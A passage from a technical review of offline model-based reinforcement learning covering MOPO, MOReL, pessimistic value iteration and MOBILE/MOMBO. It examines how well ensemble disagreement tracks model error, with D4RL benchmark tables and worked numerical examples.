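With rewards up to 1 and γ = 0.99, the formula gives λ = 99. This leads to the lower bound of −28.2 in the table, which is true but useless because the action's reward can't be negative. The guarantee on the learned policy is also too loose. If u is only 0.01 at every step, E is 1 and the bound on the loss is 2 × 99 × 1 = 198, although the maximum return is 100. To guarantee a loss of at most 10, u would have to stay below about 0.0005.

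Yu and colleagues used values of λ between 0.5 and 5 in their benchmark runs, and either 0.5 or 1 for HalfCheetah, a simulated running task. *Deterministic Uncertainty Propagation for Improved Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Akgül, Haußmann and Kandemir, 2024) cites a largest reward per step of at least about 11.7 for this task, which would make the theoretical λ about 1,160.

The theory requires u to bound a share of probability, which is never more than 1, but the experiments used the largest predicted noise, a standard deviation that can be any size, so the two are not in the same units. Yu and colleagues state that this estimator has no theoretical guarantee. They treat λ as a setting to tune, larger if u understates the error and smaller if it overstates it. On most datasets they tried 1 and 5 and reported the value with the best final performance. This is possible on a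 benchmark with a simulator, but a hospital with only its records can't score candidate policies this way.

Total variation is also a strict measure for robots. If the physics is deterministic and the model predicts a position that is wrong by a micrometre, D is 1 because the model puts all of the probability in the wrong place. Yu and colleagues give an alternative that uses distance in the state space. If moving the state by one unit never changes its value by more than L, then u only has to bound the distance between the predicted and the real next state (for deterministic dynamics), and λ is γL. A small L would justify a single-digit λ. But they note that it is generally impossible to verify such an L from fixed data, so this argument can't be used to justify the λ in the experiments either.

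The requirement on u is the weaker part of the argument, because ensemble members can agree on a wrong answer, as the straight-line models did earlier. Without assumptions about the environment, nobody can prove that disagreement bounds the error. There is no such proof for predicted noise either, because training fits it to the scatter in the recorded outcomes, and nothing in the loss makes it grow where there are no data. The theorem therefore explains why a good error estimate would make a policy safe, but it doesn't establish that an ensemble provides one.

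### MOReL's bad terminal state

*MOReL* (Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues, 2020) replaces the gradual penalty with a yes-or-no decision. A state-action pair counts as known if the model's error D there is guaranteed to be at most a small number α. Every other pair counts as unknown, even if the model is accurate there. In the modified model, every unknown pair leads to an extra state called HALT, which the policy can never leave and which gives a large negative reward at every step.

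With rewards between −1 and 1 and a known starting state, Kidambi and colleagues proved that the return in this modified model exceeds the true return by at most 2γα/(1 − γ)². They also proved that a policy that is optimal in the modified model falls short of the best policy by at most

4γα / (1 − γ)² + 2/(1 − γ) · average of γ^T

where T is the number of steps before the best policy first takes an unknown action. The square of the horizon is back, but it now multiplies only the error on known pairs. With γ = 0.99 and α = 0.001, the first term is about 40, on a scale of returns from −100 to 100. The second term is about 181 if the best policy leaves known territory after 10 steps, and about 1.3 if it does so after 500.

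No algorithm can remove the second term in general. To prove this, Kidambi and colleagues built a chain of states in which only one of three actions leads forward, and the data don't show which one. For γ = 0.99, the chain has about 47 states, and any policy learned from the data needs at least 10,000 steps on average to get through it. In such cases, the loss matches the upper bound up to a logarithmic factor.

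In practice, Kidambi and colleagues also used an ensemble to detect unknown pairs. They trained four models and measured the largest difference between any two of their predictions. A pair counts as unknown if this difference exceeds a threshold, which they set at the average difference over the dataset plus a tuned multiple of the standard deviation. The guarantee therefore has the same gap as MOPO's, because a pair counts as known if all four models agree on a wrong prediction.

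A threshold only requires that the pairs with large errors have higher disagreement than the rest, while a penalty requires the disagreement to be roughly proportional to the error. A penalty with a practical λ can also fail if the false reward is large enough. If the model wrongly predicted a reward of 40 for the unfamiliar action above, a λ of 5 would reduce it only to 38.5 and the policy would still take the action, whereas a threshold of 0.2 would rule the action out at any predicted reward. But a threshold has no effect on disagreement below it, so a policy could take a hundred steps with u = 0.19 without losing any reward, although the errors may accumulate. A penalty lowers the reward for each of those steps. It also allows the brief risky detours mentioned earlier.

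Hard thresholds are still in use. *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cuts off rollouts in uncertain regions and shows that this is equivalent to planning in a model like MOReL's, except that the terminal state gives zero reward. Zero is the worst possible outcome only if rewards are never negative. If the reward penalizes energy use at each step, a policy could gain by entering an uncertain region to end the episode.

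### Pessimistic value iteration

MOPO and MOReL both reason about a learned model. Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, showed that the same principle holds more generally. Their procedure works backwards from the last step of an episode. At each step it estimates the Bellman update from the data, subtracts a penalty Γ(s,a), and picks the action with the highest result. The condition on Γ resembles the one on u: with high probability, it must be at least as large as the error of the estimated update for all states, actions and steps at once. Then

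best return − return of the learned policy ≤ 2 · average sum of Γ along the best policy's path

Unlike in MOPO's guarantee, the path here runs through the real environment and not through the model.

A learner that doesn't subtract Γ picks the action with the highest estimate. Even if each estimate is right on average, the highest is likely to be one that came out too high by chance. Jin and colleagues call this spurious correlation, because the choice of action and the errors in the estimates come from the same data.

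Suppose one action earns 0.5 on average and has been tried 400 times, while twenty others earn 0 on average and have each been tried once. Every reward has noise with a standard deviation of 1. The estimate for the good action will be close to 0.5, but the highest of the twenty single tries will be about 1.9 on average. A learner that picks the action with the highest estimate will pick a bad one more than 99 per cent of the time. If it first subtracts 3/√n from each estimate, where n is the number of tries, the good action's estimate drops by 0.15 to about 0.35 and the others drop by 3. The learner then picks a bad action less than 1 per cent of the time.

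In this example, the loss is guaranteed to be at most twice the penalty of the best action, or 0.3, and adding other bad actions that were rarely tried barely changes this limit. Earlier theory mostly assumed that the data covered all states and actions reasonably well. The main advance by Jin and colleagues is to require coverage only of the states and actions that the best policy visits, without needing to know which policy that is. If the data cover these well enough, the limit on the loss shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of recorded episodes. The learned policy can also be much better than the recorded behaviour, since it doesn't matter how often the recordings contain bad actions.

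In environments with finitely many states and actions, one can compute a suitable Γ from the number of times each state-action pair occurs in the data. *Towards Instance-Optimal Offline Reinforcement Learning with Pessimism* (2021) divides a constant by the square root of this count, so quadrupling the count halves the penalty. A pair that never occurs gets the same penalty as a pair that occurs once.

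Jin and colleagues also derive a Γ for linear environments, where rewards and transition probabilities are linear functions of known features. This Γ is a multiple of the posterior standard deviation in Bayesian linear regression. In the earlier example with nine observations at (1,0), the posterior variance is 0.1 at (1,0) and 1 at (0,1), so the penalty is about three times as large in the direction without data.

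"Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?" proves that pessimistic value iteration is minimax optimal in linear environments, up to factors that depend on the number of features and the length of the episode. For any algorithm, there is some linear environment and dataset on which its loss is at least a constant times the uncertainty along the best policy's path. Pessimistic value iteration stays within those factors of this bound in every linear environment, so no algorithm can have a substantially better worst case. A less cautious algorithm may still do better in most environments found in practice.

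For neural networks the guarantees are much weaker. Akgül and colleagues derived a bound for methods that estimate the penalty by sampling next states from the model, which they call prohibitively loose. For HalfCheetah, with ten samples per step and 95 per cent confidence, the square root in the formula alone is about 3,100, while the discounted return can reach about 1,170. The full bound multiplies this square root by twice the episode length and by the size of the network's weights. Their own method gives a tighter bound by calculating how uncertainty propagates through the network instead of sampling.

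### The cost of too much pessimism

MOPO's guarantee includes the term 2λE(π), so doubling λ doubles the possible loss. Kidambi and colleagues measured this effect in 2020 on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, by varying MOReL's threshold. They set the threshold as a multiple of the largest disagreement between the models on the dataset, and ended the episode without an extra negative reward whenever the disagreement exceeded the threshold.

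| Threshold | Return in the modified model | True return |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1,315 | 2,082 |
| 0.2 | 2,480 | 3,244 |
| 0.5 | 3,075 | 3,360 |
| 1 | 3,543 | 3,596 |
| 5 | 3,246 | 3,028 |
| None | 3,656 | 2,810 |

Up to a threshold of 1, the modified model underestimates the true return, as a lower bound should. With a looser threshold or none, it overestimates the return. The strictest threshold gave a worse policy than no pessimism. Kidambi and colleagues attribute this partly to the training process, since it is hard to improve a policy step by step when many episodes end abruptly. A gradual penalty might avoid that problem, but not the loss of good actions that lie outside the data.

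Ni, Derman and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, isolated that loss in a choice between two slot machines. The dataset contains only plays of the first machine, which pays out half the time. Disagreement among the ensemble's members was about ten times as large for the second machine as for the first. With a large enough λ, the policy always plays the first machine, even if the second pays out every time.

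Ni and colleagues compared the cautious policy with one that remembers what has happened so far and maximises its average return over all the ensemble's models. In a test of 100 plays, this policy tried the second machine for a while and then settled on the better one. It did slightly worse than the cautious policy when the second machine was bad and much better when it was good. This doesn't contradict the minimax result of Jin and colleagues, whose guarantee is weak when the data never show the best action. A pessimistic policy is chosen to guard against the worst model that fits the data, while Ni and colleagues' policy is chosen to do well on average over the models that fit.

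Averaging requires that the ensemble's models be a fair sample of what the second machine might do, and that the user can tolerate a few bad plays. Bad plays may be acceptable for a system that recommends films, but a doctor can't try an untested dose on a patient just to find out whether it works. In larger tasks, Ni and colleagues still use disagreement to decide when to stop a rollout, but they don't use it to lower the reward.

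## Measurements: how closely disagreement follows the actual error

No theorem guarantees that the members of an ensemble disagree at least as much as the environment model is wrong, so researchers have measured how disagreement compares with the actual error. They can do this with a simulator, which gives the true next state for any state and action. Many methods still assume that the two are closely related. *Regularized Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Hybrid Bayesian Belief* (2026) states that prediction error outside the data is "typically highly correlated with epistemic uncertainty". *Conservative Equilibrium Discovery in Offline Game-Theoretic Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) penalises the range of the members' predicted rewards and explicitly assumes that the members differ where the data contain little information.

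### Penalty formulas

Suppose for simplicity that the next state is a single number, and that member m predicts a mean μₘ and a standard deviation σₘ for it. In its experiments, MOPO used the largest predicted noise, the greatest σₘ of any member. MOReL used the largest pairwise difference, the greatest distance between two members' means. The ensemble standard deviation is the square root of the total variance introduced earlier, so it combines the spread of the means with the average predicted noise.

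In the earlier example, three members predicted a robot's next position as 1.0, 1.2 and 1.7 metres when trained on little data, and as 1.28, 1.30 and 1.32 metres when trained on much more. The predicted noise had a standard deviation of 0.2 in both cases.

| Penalty | Little data | Much data |
|---|---|---|
| Largest predicted noise | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Largest pairwise difference | 0.70 | 0.04 |
| Ensemble standard deviation | 0.36 | 0.20 |

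The largest predicted noise doesn't depend on the disagreement, so it is the same in both columns. The ensemble standard deviation falls with the extra data but can't drop below 0.20, because the robot's wheels still slip.

Two further penalties compare the members' whole predicted distributions. The first, the variance of log-likelihoods, comes from LOMPO, an offline method for learning from images. LOMPO draws a next state s′ from one member, computes the state's likelihood under each member, and takes the variance of the logarithms. When all members predict the same noise σ, each logarithm is a constant minus (s′ − μₘ)²/(2σ²). If the drawn state is 1.2, the subtracted amounts are 0.5, 0 and 3.1, and their variance is about 1.9. If the drawn state is 1.0, the variance is about 7.7. The penalty for the same action can therefore differ fourfold depending on which state is drawn. It also depends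 strongly on the predicted noise, since halving σ multiplies it by 16 for the same s′.

The leave-one-out divergence measures how much the distribution of one randomly chosen member differs from the combined distribution of the others. It uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero for identical distributions. In the example, it is about 3.6 if the member that predicts 1.7 is chosen, but only 0.4 if the one that predicts 1.2 is chosen.

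### Errors on new data and under exploitation

Lu, Ball and colleagues compared these penalties on the simulated robots HalfCheetah and Hopper in *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2021; conference publication 2022).

In the transfer test, an ensemble was trained on one D4RL dataset and tested on recordings of the same robot under other policies. For example, an ensemble trained on random movements might have to predict an expert's movements. At each step, the penalty was compared with the squared error of the predicted next state. Because the simulators' physics is deterministic, this error is the squared distance between the predicted and true next states. MOPO's alternative guarantee requires u to bound that distance.

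The transfer test uses states that some real policy reached. A policy trained inside the model may reach quite different states, so Lu and colleagues added a replay test. They trained policies inside the model without any penalty and compared their predicted returns with their returns in the simulator. They recorded rollouts from the five policies whose returns the model overestimated most, then loaded every state and action from these rollouts into the simulator to see what would have happened next.

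The table gives rank correlations between penalty and error. The correlation is 1 if ranking the cases by penalty gives the same order as ranking them by error, and 0 if the two orders are unrelated.

| Penalty | HalfCheetah, transfer | Hopper, transfer | HalfCheetah, replay | Hopper, replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest predicted noise | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.73 |
| Largest pairwise difference | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.58 | 0.75 |
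| Ensemble standard deviation | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.61 | 0.79 |
| Variance of log-likelihoods | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.04 | 0.50 |
| Leave-one-out divergence | 0.03 | 0.11 | −0.02 | 0.22 |

Suppose we pick two steps at random and guess that the one with the larger penalty also has the larger error. If penalty and error have a joint normal distribution, this guess is right about 80 per cent of the time when their rank correlation is 0.8 and about 71 per cent of the time when it is 0.6, compared with 50 per cent by chance.

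The ensemble standard deviation has a small lead in every column. The variance of log-likelihoods and the leave-one-out divergence are nearly useless in several tests, as their erratic values in the example suggest. On HalfCheetah, the better penalties all do clearly worse in the replay test, the only one that resembles their actual use. Lu and colleagues concluded that better penalties are needed to detect the errors that arise in training.

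The largest predicted noise does surprisingly well for a penalty that ignores disagreement, probably because these simulators have no real noise. The scatter a member predicts can therefore only describe its own typical errors, and if a region was hard to fit on the training data, nearby regions are probably hard too. This explanation wouldn't apply to a robot whose wheels slip at random.

Lu and colleagues also report Pearson correlations, which are high only if the penalty rises linearly with the error. These were lower, between 0.41 and 0.67 for the better penalties. The shape of the relation matters because the algorithm subtracts the penalty itself from the reward. The ensemble variance, for instance, ranks cases almost exactly as the ensemble standard deviation does, but it is far larger for the worst cases relative to the rest. In later training runs, the variance penalty gave significant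 gains on HalfCheetah but never high scores on Hopper.

### Wrong predictions and unfamiliar states

The members of an ensemble might disagree because a prediction is wrong or merely because the input is unlike the training data. To separate the two, Lu and colleagues measured how far each simulated state and action was from the nearest one in the dataset. They then tested how well each penalty picks out the 10 per cent of steps with the largest errors and the 10 per cent furthest from the data. The ensemble standard deviation was higher for a large-error step than for one of the remaining steps 90 per cent of the time, and higher for a distant step than for a nearer one 79 per cent of the time.

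The penalties therefore follow model error more closely than distance from the data. This suits MOPO, whose guarantee is about error. A policy can use states outside the recordings if the model predicts them accurately, and Lu and colleagues suggest that the success of these methods may depend on such states. One of their Hopper rollouts includes both steps close to the data with wrong predictions and steps far from the data with accurate ones.

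Disagreement works less well as an alarm. Steps with the worst 1 per cent of errors had a higher ensemble standard deviation than an ordinary step 93 per cent of the time, but the average precision was only 0.25. This means that about three out of four alarms would be false, averaged over looser and stricter alarm settings.

Lu and colleagues also found that the median error grows with the number of steps in a rollout. In a single rollout, however, the error typically jumps for a few steps and then drops back, because the simulated robot returns to states that the model predicts well. They took this as an argument for penalising the bad steps without ending the rollout, which is closer to MOPO than to MOReL.

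### Ensemble size, rollout length and tuning

MOPO trains seven members, computes the penalty from all of them and uses the best five to predict the next state. MOReL uses four for both purposes. Lu and colleagues found no ensemble size that was best everywhere. Adding members raised the correlation in some cases and lowered it in others, depending on the robot, the dataset and the penalty. A maximum over ten members is usually larger than a maximum over five, so anyone who uses the largest predicted noise or the largest pairwise difference as the penalty has to tune λ again after changing the ensemble size. Adding members barely changes the ensemble standard deviation.

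They then tested their findings in training. They used the standard deviation of a ten-member ensemble and rollouts of 20 steps, compared with at most five steps in MOPO, and let the algorithm adjust λ automatically towards one fixed target. They kept these settings for all 12 D4RL datasets of walking and running robots. The average score was 49.0, compared with 34.2 for MOPO with settings tuned separately for each dataset. Picking the better of two such setups for each dataset raised the average to 57.8.

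A full search over penalty type, λ, rollout length and number of members for each dataset raised the average to 65.2. The best penalty found was the ensemble standard deviation or variance on nine of the 12 datasets and the largest predicted noise on the other three. Rollouts as long as 47 steps and values of λ up to 39 worked best on some datasets, far outside the range Yu and colleagues tried.

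The 43 per cent gain is good evidence that the original settings were poor, but weaker evidence that a better correlation with the error produces a better policy, because it came from changing the penalty, the rollout length, the number of ensemble members and the treatment of λ together. The full search took about 200 GPU hours per dataset and relied on scores from the simulator.

### Later measurements on robot models

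*Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (Singh, 2026) examined RWM-U, a five-member ensemble that models a four-legged robot. Its penalty is the standard deviation of the members' mean predictions. On ten recorded 20-second episodes, this measure of disagreement had a rank correlation of 0.90 with the actual error over 100-step rollouts.

The disagreement was, however, much smaller than the actual error. If the members' spread were a correct standard deviation, about 68 per cent of errors would be smaller than it, but over 100 steps only 4.6 per cent were. To reach 68 per cent, Singh had to multiply the spread by 6.6 at one step, by 31 over 100 steps and by 42 over 368 steps. A single λ cannot correct for this growing factor, because a λ that suits the early steps is too small for the later ones.

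Singh found two reasons why the ensemble's spread was too small. First, the five members share 89 per cent of their parameters. Members trained separately had a larger spread, though it was still too small. Second, the software gives every member the ensemble's average prediction as its next input, so errors in the prediction accumulate from step to step but differences between the members do not. When Singh let each member continue from its own predictions, the share of errors within one standard deviation rose from 4.6 to 33 per cent.

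The noise that RWM-U's members predict is worthless for another reason. The RWM-U software doesn't use the usual loss for deep ensembles. It draws a random sample from the member's prediction and squares its distance from the true outcome y. On average this gives

(μ − y)² + σ²

which is smallest when σ = 0, however wrong μ is. Training therefore pushes the predicted noise towards zero, and in the published model it was 1,827 times smaller than the error. RWM-U doesn't use this noise in its penalty, but a method based on the largest predicted noise would have had almost no penalty at all. Singh's results come from one robot with one gait, and Singh trained no policy with the corrected spread.

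*Nothing to Disagree About* reports weaker rank correlations. Its model uses camera images to predict what happens when a robot pushes a T-shaped block. The correlation between disagreement and the error in the block's position was 0.56 one step ahead, but only 0.22 by step 15 of a rollout. At 0.22, the bet described above wins about 57 per cent of the time.

Part of the gap between the two studies comes from how they group steps. Singh pooled all the steps of a rollout. Errors and disagreement both grow during a rollout, so pooling raises their correlation even if disagreement doesn't separate accurate rollouts from inaccurate ones at the same step. In the block-pushing task, step number alone ranked the pooled errors as well as disagreement did, so that paper compares cases within a single step. In Singh's data, disagreement ranked errors better than step number did, so pooling can't explain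 all of the 0.90 correlation.

*Nothing to Disagree About* also changed the simulated world during a rollout. When the floor became slippery, the error in the block's position rose to 2.8 times its normal size, while disagreement fell by 23 per cent. A change in the lighting, which does not affect the block, raised disagreement by 13 per cent. This happened because the members hardly used the block's motion; removing it from their input changed the prediction error by at most a few per cent. They therefore could not detect that the block was sliding further than before.

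In offline learning, the usual problem is that a new policy takes actions that the recordings lack. Untypical actions are closer to this problem than a slippery floor, which is a change in the environment. With untypical actions, the error was 2.6 times as large by step 10, but disagreement was only 1.2 times as large. The ensemble had only three members, trained for much less time than the published model they imitate, so the exact figures may not hold for a stronger ensemble.

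Vakalis (2026), in *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models*, found a similar limit with a five-member ensemble. The rank correlation between disagreement and error was 0.68 when the actions came from a policy trained for the task, but 0.03, indistinguishable from zero, when the actions were random. Error was measured in the network's internal features, not in physical positions.

### Evidence from supervised learning

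Far more measurements exist for ordinary prediction tasks, where no policy is involved. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, trained image classifiers and tested them under 16 kinds of distortion, such as blur, each at five strengths. Under mild distortion, the methods they compared were about equally well calibrated. Under strong distortion, ensembles of ten networks were the best calibrated and the most accurate, but their calibration got worse too. A simple correction fitted on undistorted pictures worked well on other undistorted pictures but failed on strongly distorted ones. Good calibration on recorded data therefore doesn't guarantee good calibration on the states that a new policy visits.

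Ovadia and colleagues also checked whether ensembles do better merely because they contain more weights. They doubled the width of single networks and found no improvement under medium or strong distortion. The first five members provided most of an ensemble's benefit, although adding more, up to 50, still helped a little.

*Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* (Abe, Buchanan and colleagues, 2022) compared an ensemble of four standard-size networks with one much wider network that predicted equally well overall. The wide network improved on a single standard network for mostly the same pictures as the ensemble did. The correlation between the two sets of improvements was 0.81 on ordinary test pictures and 0.76 on newly collected ones. This agrees with the later theorem by Dern and colleagues, in which the members' spread measures how much a wider network would change the prediction.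 It conflicts with the results of Ovadia and colleagues, possibly because Abe and colleagues chose a wide network that matched the ensemble's performance, which doubling the width doesn't necessarily achieve.

Ensemble members disagree more on unfamiliar pictures, but each single network is also less certain about those pictures. Abe and colleagues also compared familiar and unfamiliar pictures for which the single networks were equally uncertain, and found almost the same disagreement on both. In 13 ensembles, the differences were at most a few percentage points or not statistically significant. So disagreement contained little information about unfamiliarity that a single network's own uncertainty lacked. This may also partly explain why the largest predicted noise came so close to the other penalties in the tests by Lu and colleagues.

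If single-network uncertainty is informative, a score that includes it should find errors better than disagreement alone. *Disagreeing for All the Wrong Reasons* tested this in a simulation of reviewers who can check only 10 per cent of a classifier's decisions. Ranking by disagreement caught between 13 and 65 percentage points fewer errors than ranking by total entropy. Disagreement misses cases where every member is unsure in the same way. For example, if every member gives a picture a 52 per cent chance of being genuine, they agree perfectly, but the decision is wrong almost half the time. Adding members didn't help. In the setting where disagreement did best, its shortfall grew from 13 points with three members to 57 points with 50. The paper used artificial data and no trained classifier.

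*Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* tests real networks that predict air pressure and friction on the surface of a car. In an ensemble of five networks trained on cars with a sloping rear, the rank correlation between disagreement and error was about 0.55. For a single network with a Gaussian-process output, the correlation was about 0.73 using its total uncertainty and 0.61 using the epistemic part alone, so here too the total ranked errors better.

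The raw spread of the five members' predictions was about a third of what it should have been, and intervals meant to contain 95 per cent of the true values contained 68 per cent. Multiplying the spread by a factor fitted on other cars of the same type fixed this, and the correction still worked well for other body types. But on estate cars the pressure error grew by 35 per cent and the spread by only 11 per cent. On notchbacks, which differ less from the training cars than estate cars do, the error grew slightly and the ensemble could barely distinguish them from familiar cars.

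These results support a penalty that includes predicted noise, such as the ensemble standard deviation. In random environments, however, such a penalty lowers the reward for every action with an unpredictable outcome, even where the model is right. Lu and colleagues tested only deterministic simulators, where this problem doesn't arise.

### Correlation when a policy searches for errors

These correlations describe typical cases, which are not the ones a policy chooses. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that even a small model error can become dangerous once a policy optimises against it.

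A small calculation shows how little a correlation can reveal about this. Take 1,000 possible actions, and let the penalty rank their errors perfectly with one exception: the action with the largest error has the smallest penalty. For n actions, the rank correlation in this situation is

1 − 6/(n + 1)

With n = 1,000 that is 0.994, better than any measurement above. If the one large error makes the predicted reward too high, the policy will still choose this action. Raising λ makes this more likely because every other action has a larger penalty.

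A modest correlation can also be harmless. Many of the cases that lower it may be accurate predictions that disagreement ranks slightly out of order, which makes no difference to the policy. Squared error also treats overestimates and underestimates alike, although underestimating an action's value can't lead a policy to take it. A cautious policy needs a large penalty on the errors that inflate the predicted return.

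The replay test by Lu and colleagues comes closest to measuring this, because its rollouts come from policies that had found such errors, but those policies were trained without a penalty. Training with a penalty maximises r − λu, which steers the policy towards places where the predicted reward is too high and the members agree. Such places may be rare in the rollouts of an unpenalised policy, because its training did not favour agreement. The correlation measured on those rollouts can therefore be high even if a penalised policy would find such places.

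## Benchmark experiments with ensembles of environment models

Correlations alone can't show whether a penalty leads to good policies, so researchers train policies with the penalty inside the environment model and then run them in the simulator.

### The training loop

Most of the methods below share one training loop, which grew out of two earlier methods. PETS, by Chua and colleagues (2018), trains a deep ensemble and picks actions by simulating many action sequences. MBPO, by Janner and colleagues (2019), uses such an ensemble to train a policy on short rollouts from recorded states. Both collect new data from the real environment as they learn. MOPO drops this part and adds a penalty:

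1. Train seven members on the recordings. For the simulation, use the five with the smallest prediction errors on 1,000 recorded steps that were kept out of training.
2. Pick a recorded state at random and let the current policy choose an action.
3. Pick one of the five members at random and draw the next state and reward from its prediction.
4. Subtract λu(s,a) from the reward and store the step. Continue from the new state until the rollout has one or five steps, depending on the dataset.
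5. Train the policy on batches of 256 steps, of which 5 per cent are recorded and the rest simulated. Then return to step 2 with the improved policy.

For the last step, MOPO uses soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard algorithm that trains two kinds of network. The critic learns the value function with the Bellman update, and the actor, which is the policy, learns to choose actions to which the critic assigns high values. The penalty affects the policy through the critic. If the predicted reward is 2, the penalty 0.3 and the value of the next state 100, then with γ = 0.99 the critic learns a value of 1.7 + 99 = 100.7 instead of 101. This difference is small, but if every later step also has a penalty of 0.3, the value falls by 30.

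The loop is somewhat conservative even without a penalty. A five-step rollout can't stray far from the recordings, and since each step uses a randomly chosen ensemble member, the policy can't rely on the errors of any one member.

### MOPO's experiments

Yu and colleagues tested MOPO on 12 D4RL datasets, four for each of the simulated robots HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d. The "random" datasets come from an untrained policy and the "medium" ones from a partly trained policy. The "medium-replay" datasets, which Yu and colleagues call "mixed", contain everything recorded while a policy was learning. The "medium-expert" datasets combine recordings of an expert policy with those of a weaker one.

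The table shows average scores as published in 2020. MBPO has no penalty. The last column gives the results Kidambi and colleagues reported for MOReL.

| Robot | Copying the recorded actions | MBPO | MOPO | MOReL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 28 | 29 | 49 | 40 |
| Hopper | 39 | 29 | 33 | 88 |
| Walker2d | 9 | 13 | 29 | 65 |
| All 12 datasets | 25 | 24 | 37 | 64 |

MOPO beat MBPO on 11 of the 12 datasets, although it had one more setting to tune. The exception was the medium-expert data for Hopper, where MBPO scored 56, MOPO 24 and plain copying 112. MOPO was also weak on the medium datasets. Yu and colleagues suspect that the actions in these datasets vary too little for the model to generalise well.

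MOPO's standard penalty is the largest predicted noise, so the benchmark scores above don't measure how well disagreement works. Yu and colleagues tested disagreement in a separate experiment, using the greatest distance between any member's mean and the average of the means as the penalty. They also tried the model's true prediction error, taken from the simulator, as a penalty. Besides two D4RL datasets, they used two tasks that differ from the recorded behaviour. In one, HalfCheetah has to jump, but the recordings only show it running. In the other, a four-legged robot has to run at 30 degrees to its recorded direction. The results are average returns, not D4RL scores.

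| Penalty | HalfCheetah, medium-replay | Walker2d, medium-replay | HalfCheetah, jumping | Four-legged robot, 30 degrees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6,409 | 1,421 | −981 | 19 |
| Disagreement | 6,449 | 1,924 | 3,577 | 2,256 |
| Largest predicted noise | 6,406 | 1,916 | 4,017 | 2,531 |
| True model error | 6,984 | not measured | 3,819 | not measured |

On the D4RL datasets, penalties based on disagreement and on predicted noise worked equally well. On the HalfCheetah dataset, the penalty didn't raise the average return, but it made the results more consistent between runs. The penalty mattered much more on the new tasks, where the policy has to leave the recorded behaviour, and predicted noise did somewhat better than disagreement on these tasks.

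Without a penalty, returns on the jumping task varied widely, with a standard deviation of 5,625 over six runs. MBPO, which Yu and colleagues describe as essentially MOPO without the penalty, reached 2,971 on the same task. The 30-degree task gives stronger evidence that the penalty helps, because both versions without it failed, with returns of 19 and 14 and little variation between runs.

With a penalty, MOPO could do considerably better than the episodes in its data. On the jumping task, the best recorded episode would have earned 1,809, less than half of MOPO's average return. But when Yu and colleagues raised the angle for the four-legged robot from 30 to 60 degrees, MOPO's return fell to 841, compared with 1,954 for the best recorded episode, and at 90 degrees it was −503.

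### Why MOReL scored higher

MOReL averaged 64 and MOPO 37, but this doesn't prove that a threshold is better than a gradual penalty, because the two methods differ in many other ways. MOReL uses a different algorithm to train the policy and much longer rollouts. Kidambi and colleagues also assume that the reward function is known, whereas MOPO learns it. Which method scored higher also depended on the robot, with MOReL ahead on all eight Hopper and Walker2d datasets and MOPO ahead on all four HalfCheetah datasets.

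In a more informative comparison, Kidambi and colleagues trained policies with and without MOReL's threshold on their own datasets, keeping the rest of the method the same. Without the threshold, the policies at first did about as well as earlier offline methods. After a few hundred rounds of policy improvement, however, their real return often collapsed on three of the four robots, while MOReL's kept rising or stayed level. One would expect this if policies take time to learn to exploit the model's errors. The apparent benefit of a threshold therefore depends on when training stops.

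MOReL's performance still depends on the quality of its data. When the data came from an untrained policy instead of a partly trained one, its return fell from 3,642 to 2,354 on Hopper and from 3,709 to 1,290 on Walker2d.

### MOBILE: uncertainty about value

The penalties in MOPO and MOReL measure uncertainty about the next state, whether or not that uncertainty matters for the reward. Suppose three members again predict that a robot's next position will be 1.0, 1.2 and 1.7 metres. The difference may be harmless on an open floor but is important if a staircase begins at 1.5 metres, yet the members disagree by the same amount in both cases.

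Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Model-Bellman Inconsistency for Model-based Offline Reinforcement Learning*, therefore proposed MOBILE, which measures disagreement about value. For each predicted next state s′, it computes the Bellman target

r + γQ(s′, a′)

where a′ is the action that the policy would take in s′. The penalty depends on how much these targets differ.

If the reward is 1, γ is 0.99 and every position on the open floor has a value of 50, all three targets are 50.5 and the penalty is zero. If the position beyond the edge of the staircase has a value of only 10, the targets are 50.5, 50.5 and 10.9. Their standard deviation is about 18.7, so the penalty strongly discourages the action.

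This measure is closer to what the theory requires, since the guarantee by Jin and colleagues needs a bound on the error of the Bellman update, not the next state. Sun and colleagues report that the measure tracks this error much more closely than earlier penalties. But it relies on a value function that the program is still learning. If the critic wrongly gives the staircase a value of 50 as well, the penalty disappears. It also disappears in a deterministic environment if the model is perfect, a case that *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) examines.

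### MOMBO: calculating the spread without sampling

MOBILE estimates the spread of the targets from ten random draws of the next state, so the penalty varies by chance. MOMBO, introduced by Akgül and colleagues in 2024, instead describes the next state by a mean and a variance and calculates how each layer of the critic changes them.

In a linear layer, the mean of each output is the weighted sum of the input means, and its variance is the sum of the input variances times the squared weights. The next operation, called ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero. For a normally distributed input with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the mean of the result is

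μΦ(μ/σ) + σφ(μ/σ)

where φ is the standard normal density and Φ the corresponding cumulative probability. A similar formula gives the variance. For example, an input with mean 0 and variance 1 leaves the ReLU with mean 0.40 and variance 0.34. MOMBO treats this result as normally distributed again and passes it to the next layer. The final mean and standard deviation of Q give a cautious target:

r + γ · (mean of Q − β · standard deviation of Q)

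The weight β has the same role as λ. The result is approximate because the true distribution after a ReLU is not normal and the calculation ignores correlations between the units of a layer.

Akgül and colleagues compared the three methods on the 12 D4RL datasets, with four training runs each.

| Data | MOPO | MOBILE | MOMBO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 25.7 | 31.5 | 30.2 |
| Medium | 73.6 | 89.3 | 88.9 |
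| Medium-replay | 83.4 | 89.2 | 88.8 |
| Medium-expert | 88.9 | 109.3 | 109.9 |

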